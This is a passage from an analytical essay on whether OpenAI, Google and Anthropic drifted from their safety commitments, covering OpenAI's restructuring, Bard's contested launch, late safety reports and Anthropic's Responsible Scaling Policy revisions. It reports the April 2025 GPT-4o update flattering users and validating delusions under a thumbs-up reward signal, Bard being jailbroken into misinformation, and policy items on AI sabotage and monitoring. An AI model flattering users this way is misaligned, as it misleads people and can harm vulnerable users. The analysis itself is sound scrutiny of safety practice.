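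Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the share of computing power it was promised. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but his complaint was specific enough that OpenAI could have answered it by publishing the team's allocation. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers into other groups.

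That same month, Vox reported that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and it dropped the terms. The terms are relevant to the theory of superstakeholders, and they also mean that an investigator can infer very little from former employees' silence before mid-2024.

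OpenAI closed two more teams. In October 2024 it disbanded a team that advised on readiness for AGI when its head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who helped employees and the public understand the mission. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said the members would do similar work elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Work can continue after a team closes, so the closures are weaker evidence of drift than the missing computing power.

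OpenAI also took steps to strengthen safety oversight. In May 2024 its board formed a Safety and Security Committee to oversee how the company develops and releases models. Altman sat on the committee at first but left that September, when OpenAI made it independent of management.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said it planned the change because investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

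Some investors had made their money conditional on the change. Those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both supervise charities. According to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, and OpenAI dropped that part after the two officials intervened. They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions:

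- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company has the same mission as the foundation and uses the Charter's principles to carry it out.
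- By late October 2026, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also sit on the company's board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires annual public reports on the mission and 21 days' notice before the foundation approves any change to it. The officials had interests of their own, and the agreement's first numbered commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California.

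In a statement on its restructuring plan, OpenAI argued that the change would let it raise "the capital required to accomplish our mission" and that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI said the nonprofit's wealth would also grow with the company's, and that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This is slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's board tried to do so in 2023 but failed, and he spoke before the training pauses of 2026.

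Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the new structure in more detail. The coalition had opposed the original proposal but called the outcome a substantial improvement. Its main worry is that nearly the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year by a two-thirds vote, and the restructuring ended an earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself.

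The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. According to the coalition, the nonprofit had held about 2 per cent of the equity and a right to all profits above the caps. It now holds 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years. In a hypothetical example, the old caps take effect once the company has paid out $1 trillion. If total payouts reach $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If they reach $3 trillion, it gets $2.02 trillion under the old terms and $780 billion under the new ones, before any extra shares. The nonprofit therefore does better under the new terms if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but may do much worse if profits are extremely large, which is the case for which OpenAI designed the caps.

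Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). Having several suppliers should weaken each one's hold over OpenAI, as Tremblay Boire suggests, but this helps the mission less if they all want OpenAI to grow.

### Revision or drift?

OpenAI made some of these changes openly and tied them to its mission. The Charter said in 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing, which explains the lost promise of openness. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it said why the mission needed the money and limited investors' returns. Musk's own emails suggest that the need for capital was real.

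The removal of the caps is harder to classify. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many companies competing. This is a fair argument, since competition should limit any one company's profits. But a cap costs investors nothing if they never expect to reach it, so their wish for ordinary equity suggests some thought they might.

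OpenAI's December 2024 plan is stronger evidence of drift. The nonprofit's control was supposed to ensure that the mission decided the hardest cases, but OpenAI proposed to give up that control when investors wanted a simpler structure. OpenAI still said the money was for the mission, but it did not explain who could stop the company if the pursuit of money conflicted with the mission. The October 2025 safeguards exist partly because two public officials insisted on them, so the safeguards are weaker evidence of OpenAI's own priorities than the plan it first chose.

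The promise to stop and assist a rival is the clearest example of how the link between a means and its end can be lost. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise or mention the Charter. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a pause but does not specify what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to giving up its lead.

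Altman also promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain this omission. He attributed OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity. The 2018 Charter justified being at the cutting edge as a way to address AGI's effects on society, and it said when OpenAI would stop competing. The newer justification has no such limit, because more computing power can always bring more prosperity.

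In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guided its work. The Charter was still on its website that month, and the attorneys general had made the Charter's principles a condition of the restructuring, so OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise. It does not appear to have published any assessment of whether a rival meets the promise's condition, although Altman has said that AGI will probably arrive during the current American president's term.

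## Two release decisions: Google's Bard in 2023 and a ChatGPT update in 2025

Google released its Bard chatbot in March 2023 after two of its own reviewers had reportedly advised against it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT after some of its expert testers had warned that it seemed slightly wrong. Part of each company's reasoning is now public. The evidence on Bard comes mostly from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, while the evidence on ChatGPT comes mostly from OpenAI's review of its own decision, published a week after the launch.

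### What Google had promised

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed seven objectives, which the company called "concrete standards" that would govern its products and affect its business decisions. Google said it would strive to make accurate information available and would design AI systems to be "appropriately cautious". It would go ahead only where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. In appropriate cases, it would test a technology in a constrained environment first and monitor it after release. Google said it would take a long-term view even if that meant short-term sacrifices.

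Most of these promises are too vague to determine whether Google could release a particular chatbot. Nobody can calculate whether the benefits of a program that sometimes invents facts "substantially" exceed its risks. The promise of accurate information is more useful, because people rely on Google for facts.

The Principles also ruled out AI for weapons. Google removed that restriction in February 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that it has since agreed to let the US military use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Fortune notes that Google can cite rivals that accepted similar terms and the legal and business risks of refusing. Both reasons concern market position. Google made this change openly and to a different part of the Principles, so it is weak evidence about why Google released Bard two years earlier.

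### Why Google waited, and why it stopped waiting

Google had a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became very popular within weeks. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked Google's executives whether they had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and so had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. According to Gizmodo, Dean and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, also worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products.

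Dean gave reputation, a secondary aim, as the reason for Google's earlier caution. That caution is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the Principles once decided Google's choices. Concern for reputation favoured waiting while no rival had a popular chatbot, but it could favour hurrying once a rival had one. Google may therefore have reversed its decision without changing its aims.

However, Dean was speaking to employees who feared losing to a competitor, and he may have chosen the reason most likely to persuade them. Other executives talked about harm more generally. Robison (2022) reported that James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, spoke that month of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" from AI.

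Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. In January The New York Times reported that the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it took, and ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* repeats the word. A Google employee told Fortune (2023) in February that the company had brought forward its AI project timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly".

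Two press investigations that April described what happened inside Google. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and read internal documents for a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft for a report that Communications Today ran as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

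According to the Bloomberg report, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles, called a meeting in December and said that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories, and child safety still had to reach 100 per cent. She said fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, did not have to reach 99 per cent and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch. Avoiding unfair bias was the second of the seven objectives in the Principles.

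### The faulty demonstration

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Google's promotional material included a false statement from Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had photographed one with another telescope years before. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

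Google's share price may have fallen because investors were punishing the company for carelessness, in which case protecting its market standing would have required more accuracy. But Microsoft had demonstrated its own chatbot, built into the Bing search engine, the day before, and investors may have cared less about one wrong answer than about the possibility that Google was falling behind. Google could have taken the fall as a reason either to slow down or to speed up.

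One Google employee wrote in an internal group that month, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong. Staff who tested Bard reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill someone.

Google's managers responded partly by describing the product differently. In early March, the head of Bard reassured employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). People expect less accuracy from a brainstorming partner than from a search engine, so the new description made the errors seem less serious without correcting any of them.

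### The altered risk review

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. The main claims about what happened next, and the replies to them, are below.

| Claim | Source of the claim | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers recommended blocking the release | Two unnamed people, in Communications Today | Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' job to say whether to proceed (Gennai) |
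| Gennai deleted the recommendation and played down the risks | The same two people | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms" (Gennai) |
| Gennai overruled the evaluation | Unnamed people, in Insurance Journal | She added risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided (Gennai) |
| Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told executives that releasing AI was "the company priority" and "Let's get in line" | A recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff | Responsible AI remains a top priority (Google's general statement) |
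| Leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of an "experiment" | Unnamed employees, in Insurance Journal | Google chose a limited experiment because of its internal debates (Google) |

In her replies, Gennai agrees that she changed the reviewers' document and that a group of leaders from product, research and business then approved the launch. She and her critics disagree about whether her changes made the risks look larger or smaller.

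It is also unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If Gennai removed the recommendation and nobody mentioned it to them, they decided without knowing about it, much as the officials who controlled the Challenger launch never heard about the engineers' objections. Comparing the original and edited documents would settle both questions, but Google has published neither.

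The recording is the strongest piece of evidence because Gennai was talking to her own staff, not a reporter, but it is still her summary of what Walker said. She also reported that some executives told him they would maintain their safety standards.

The same unhappy employees may have spoken to both outlets, so the two investigations may not be fully independent. Employees who are overruled also have more reason than their colleagues to contact a reporter. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had run enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

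Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, with filters and disclaimers. Two weeks later, a research group found that with the right prompts Bard would produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics (Prakash, 2023, *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails*). The result suggests that the reviewers' doubts had some basis, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users saw false claims, because the group was deliberately trying to get past Bard's safeguards.

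### What the Bard record supports

A mistake is the least likely explanation for Bard's release. Google's leaders already knew that the chatbot made things up, because their own staff had told them and because Alphabet's share price had fallen sharply after Bard made a factual error in an advertisement.

The evidence for a lowered standard is much better. If the Bloomberg report is accurate, Gennai gave the old fairness score and a lower one, and cited the pace of releases as the reason. NASA's managers also came to accept more risk, but over several years and often with an engineering argument for each step. Google did so in about four months, and the main change in that time was a competitor's successful product.

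Dean's remark makes it harder to say whether Google's aim had changed. There was drift in December 2022 if Google had held Meena back out of concern for users, but not if it had done so to protect its reputation, because market standing would then have decided both the earlier caution and the later haste. An unnamed former employee later told Fox News that after a reorganisation, Google's reviews under the AI Principles shifted from how a model might affect users to "what is the business risk on us", according to Mammoth Times. This would be a clear case of drift, but it rests on one person's word.

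Google can argue that a limited release was consistent with its Principles, which promised constrained testing and monitoring after deployment. A company learns things from real users that it cannot learn in a laboratory. The argument would be stronger if Google had said beforehand which results would make it withdraw Bard.

Neither investigation found a message in which a Google manager accepted a danger to users to beat OpenAI. The closest example came from Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, who wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later. His reason was that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a margin of weeks. In the parts of the email that the Times quoted, he did not connect winning to any benefit for users.

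### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google used the word "experimental" again two years later. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model in the world, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained that the release was experimental. She said Google would collect feedback from a limited release and publish the card when the model went into full production. But TIME reports that days earlier Google had given the model to all of its free users, because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

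Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a model card with only a brief section on safety. A fuller version followed on 28 April. In it, Google said that outside testers had taken part but did not name them.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories based the accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Google and other developers made around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Fortune (2025) had already argued that the missing report also broke Google's 2023 pledge to the White House to publish a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art.

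PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, quotes two of the Seoul pledges in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. In the first, developers agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate"; in the second, they agree to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part. Google said that it had tested the model before release and was keeping its commitments. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the first pledge.

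The complaint about the second pledge is stronger. Google did not say whether any government had tested the model, even when reporters asked directly. In August it told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its public release. The pledges, as PauseAI quotes them, set no deadline for such explanations, which is presumably why the letter asked Google for a fixed timetable and for a definition of deployment as starting when the public can use a model.

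OpenAI did much the same that February, releasing a research tool called Deep Research 22 days before publishing its safety report. Because the reports came late, outsiders could not check either company's tests when doing so would have been most useful, while people were first using the product. The delay does not show that either company skipped its tests.

### How OpenAI tested the April 2025 update

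On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. No one has reported a direct order to rush the update. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, endorsed users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

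OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before launching such an update. These included A/B tests, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Test | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
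| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to go on to user tests |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model seems to experienced staff | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| A launch test for sycophancy | | Did not exist |

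OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a ChatGPT update because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though the numbers looked good. It released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". A week later, it wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), the programmer who later compared OpenAI's tax forms, thought the biggest failure was that OpenAI trusted its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The review doesn't say how often testers raise such doubts. If they find something slightly off about most updates, the warning was weaker evidence of a problem than it seems in hindsight.

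### Why users' approval misled the company

User approval is a *proxy*, something a company measures because it cannot easily measure what it wants. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help people, and people often rate helpful answers highly, but they also enjoy flattery.

Suppose a company has three versions of a chatbot whose real helpfulness, on an invented scale, is 60, 62 and 64. Flattery adds 9 points to users' ratings of the first version, 3 to the second and nothing to the third. The ratings are then 69, 65 and 64, so a company that picks the highest rating launches the least helpful version. Testing with ten times as many users would only measure the misleading ratings more precisely.

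During training, developers use *reward signals*, scores that make a model more likely to repeat the kinds of answers that earned them. For this update, OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the new signal pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, an A/B test based on the same kind of rating could not reveal that the ratings themselves were a poor guide.

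The expert testers provided the only check with a different basis, but they could report only an impression, with no number to support it. Roger Boisjoly had the same difficulty when he warned about the seals on the space shuttle Challenger.

### The reversal and the new rules

OpenAI watched the early reactions to the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

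It published a short explanation on 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That post did not mention the testers' doubts. The longer review of 2 May did, and it also announced new rules for launches:

- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on testers' impressions alone if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
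- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and would give more weight to expert testing.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first rule is demanding because it specifies what OpenAI must do when users like a model but the company's own experts don't. OpenAI also admitted publicly that it had overridden a warning, which was embarrassing and not required by law. But the admission came after users had mocked the update online for days, so a company concerned only with its reputation might have published the same review.

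### What reporters found later

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), adds details that make the decision look less innocent.

The update, which staff called HH, was one of several candidates. Four employees said that users preferred HH in the A/B test and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI's review mentions usage patterns only as one of the things such tests measure. Three employees said that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion happened outside the formal test, but in that case OpenAI's review made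 the warning sound vaguer than it was.

OpenAI's quick reversal was only partial, because the version it restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Those gains helped both users and OpenAI's market position, so the choice does not clearly favour either.

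Some secondary accounts go beyond this evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics". The Times wrote only that performance metrics won out over vibes, which describes the result but not the managers' purpose.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was public for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself that April, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

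In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions more readily. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not measure how many of them would have been ill anyway.

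### Was return rate already the goal?

In early 2023, OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because researchers asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

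Her answer links frequent use to benefit for users, and OpenAI had some evidence about that link. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. But it was a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that people were benefiting.

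In 2020, some OpenAI staff worried about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial companions, because vulnerable people were becoming attached to them. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, it announced that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT and choose a friendlier personality. Altman said the company had by then been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and some employees had already argued in 2020 for respecting adults' choices. But OpenAI was a small company when it lost Replika as a customer, and by 2025 it had far more revenue to lose by refusing.

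That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees said he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. As reported, the goal included no condition about users' welfare. OpenAI did, however, keep GPT-5 and its safeguards, and it was still adding protections for teenagers and people in distress.

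### Rivals and proxies compared

The April launch looks most like a mistake. OpenAI misread its evidence, reversed the decision within days and changed the rule that had led to it. The longer record gives some support to the idea of drift. A measure that researchers once thought irrelevant became a target for the whole company, and OpenAI kept pursuing it after a study and a failed launch had given it reason for doubt. However, OpenAI may still believe that people return because ChatGPT helps them.

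Two Google reviewers reportedly judged that Bard was not ready, and the company released it anyway. According to Gennai, it was not their job to say whether to launch, and their advice may never have reached the leaders who decided. To fix this, Google would have had to give its reviewers more power. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, which was easier to fix, and it has had one since May 2025. But there will be no test at first for the next harmful trait that users enjoy, and managers will again have to take testers' impressions seriously even though the ratings are good.

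## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind, Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with public goals, regular reports and commitments that depend on competitors. Less than nine months later it announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a log of changes, so outsiders can check what it changed and when.

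### Nine versions in under three years

The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. ASL-3, for example, includes software that blocks requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, along with stronger protection against theft of model weights.

The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and, for the early clauses on competitors, on Williams and Freund.

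| Version | Commitment to pause | Effect of competitors' conduct | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards for the next level are not ready | May loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Allows six months between full evaluations instead of three; adds a threshold for AI that advances AI research |
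| 2.1, March 2025 | Unchanged | No change listed | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | No change listed | Excludes more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped | Requires delays only in two competitive situations | Adds Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | Unchanged | Redefines the AI research threshold |
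| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Makes the AI research threshold harder to meet; gives fewer staff the full Risk Reports |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

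### Changes before 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some of them left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous.

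Version 2.0 extended the testing interval and replaced the fixed margin with an informal estimate. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests and nobody could yet measure the margin precisely. Both reasons are plausible, the lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it still relaxed each rule shortly after failing to follow it.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), published seven weeks earlier, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published eight days earlier, both still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against, where Anthropic had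 previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic explained that the danger behind ASL-3 was a large number of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in March. The most likely explanation for the timing is that Anthropic examined the rule closely when it was about to apply. It may then have found a real fault or a requirement it was not going to meet, and the changelog does not show which.

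The Opus 4 release is evidence on the other side, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution before it had established that the model required it. If Anthropic had only wanted to avoid the cost of the safeguards, it could have waited for a firmer finding.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

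| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither product users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI helps expert teams make new and worse ones | Extend those protections to more uses; advise governments on detection | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
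| AI systems with access to sensitive assets carry out sabotage | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models for dangerous goals, publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the developer's own staff including its chief executive, and the AI systems themselves |

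RAND, an American research organisation, ranks AI developers' security on a scale where Level 4 would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Earlier versions of the policy called for this level of security under the name "ASL-4". Version 3.0 makes it only a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic sets out its plans for the most advanced systems in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower goals merely because it cannot meet them. It also admits that the work may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Companies rarely acknowledge in a public policy that their secondary aims can conflict with their safety work.

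Anthropic has met some of the goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects. In October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of the target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system was meant to match everything that participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, could find together. Anthropic set this goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

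### What the Risk Reports must contain

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and internal models that pose significant additional risks. Unlike a system card, the report must assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.

If Anthropic concludes that the industry is creating a high level of risk but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy decide.

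Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes the AI research threshold, and has significant redactions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly complete copy. They can publish their disagreements but not confidential information. The July version lets the Trust ask for a review at other times. It also guarantees the full report to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now receive a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic gave its growth and the sensitivity of the information as reasons.

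### When Anthropic would still delay

Two of the clauses on competitors in Appendix A of the policy require Anthropic to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

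Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither duty to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models and each has a 70 per cent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four can do so is 24 per cent (0.7 to the fourth power). In the other 76 per cent of cases, Anthropic does not have to match its competitors, and the leader's duty to wait does not apply because Anthropic is not in the lead. A law that held all four competitors to the same standard would make it much more likely that the commitment to match them applied.

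OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, whereas Anthropic's duty as leader applies only when no rival is close behind.

In the April version, Anthropic added that it may also pause in other circumstances. It said this had always been true, which is correct because a company can pause without a policy permitting it. The addition indicates Anthropic's attitude but does not require it to pause.

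### A situation that "has not yet arisen"

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Whether a careful developer must stay at the frontier for these reasons is a larger question, but Anthropic does at least state the link between keeping up and safety.

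It then adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The July version contains the same sentence. Anthropic therefore gave up its general commitment because of a problem it expected but had not yet faced.

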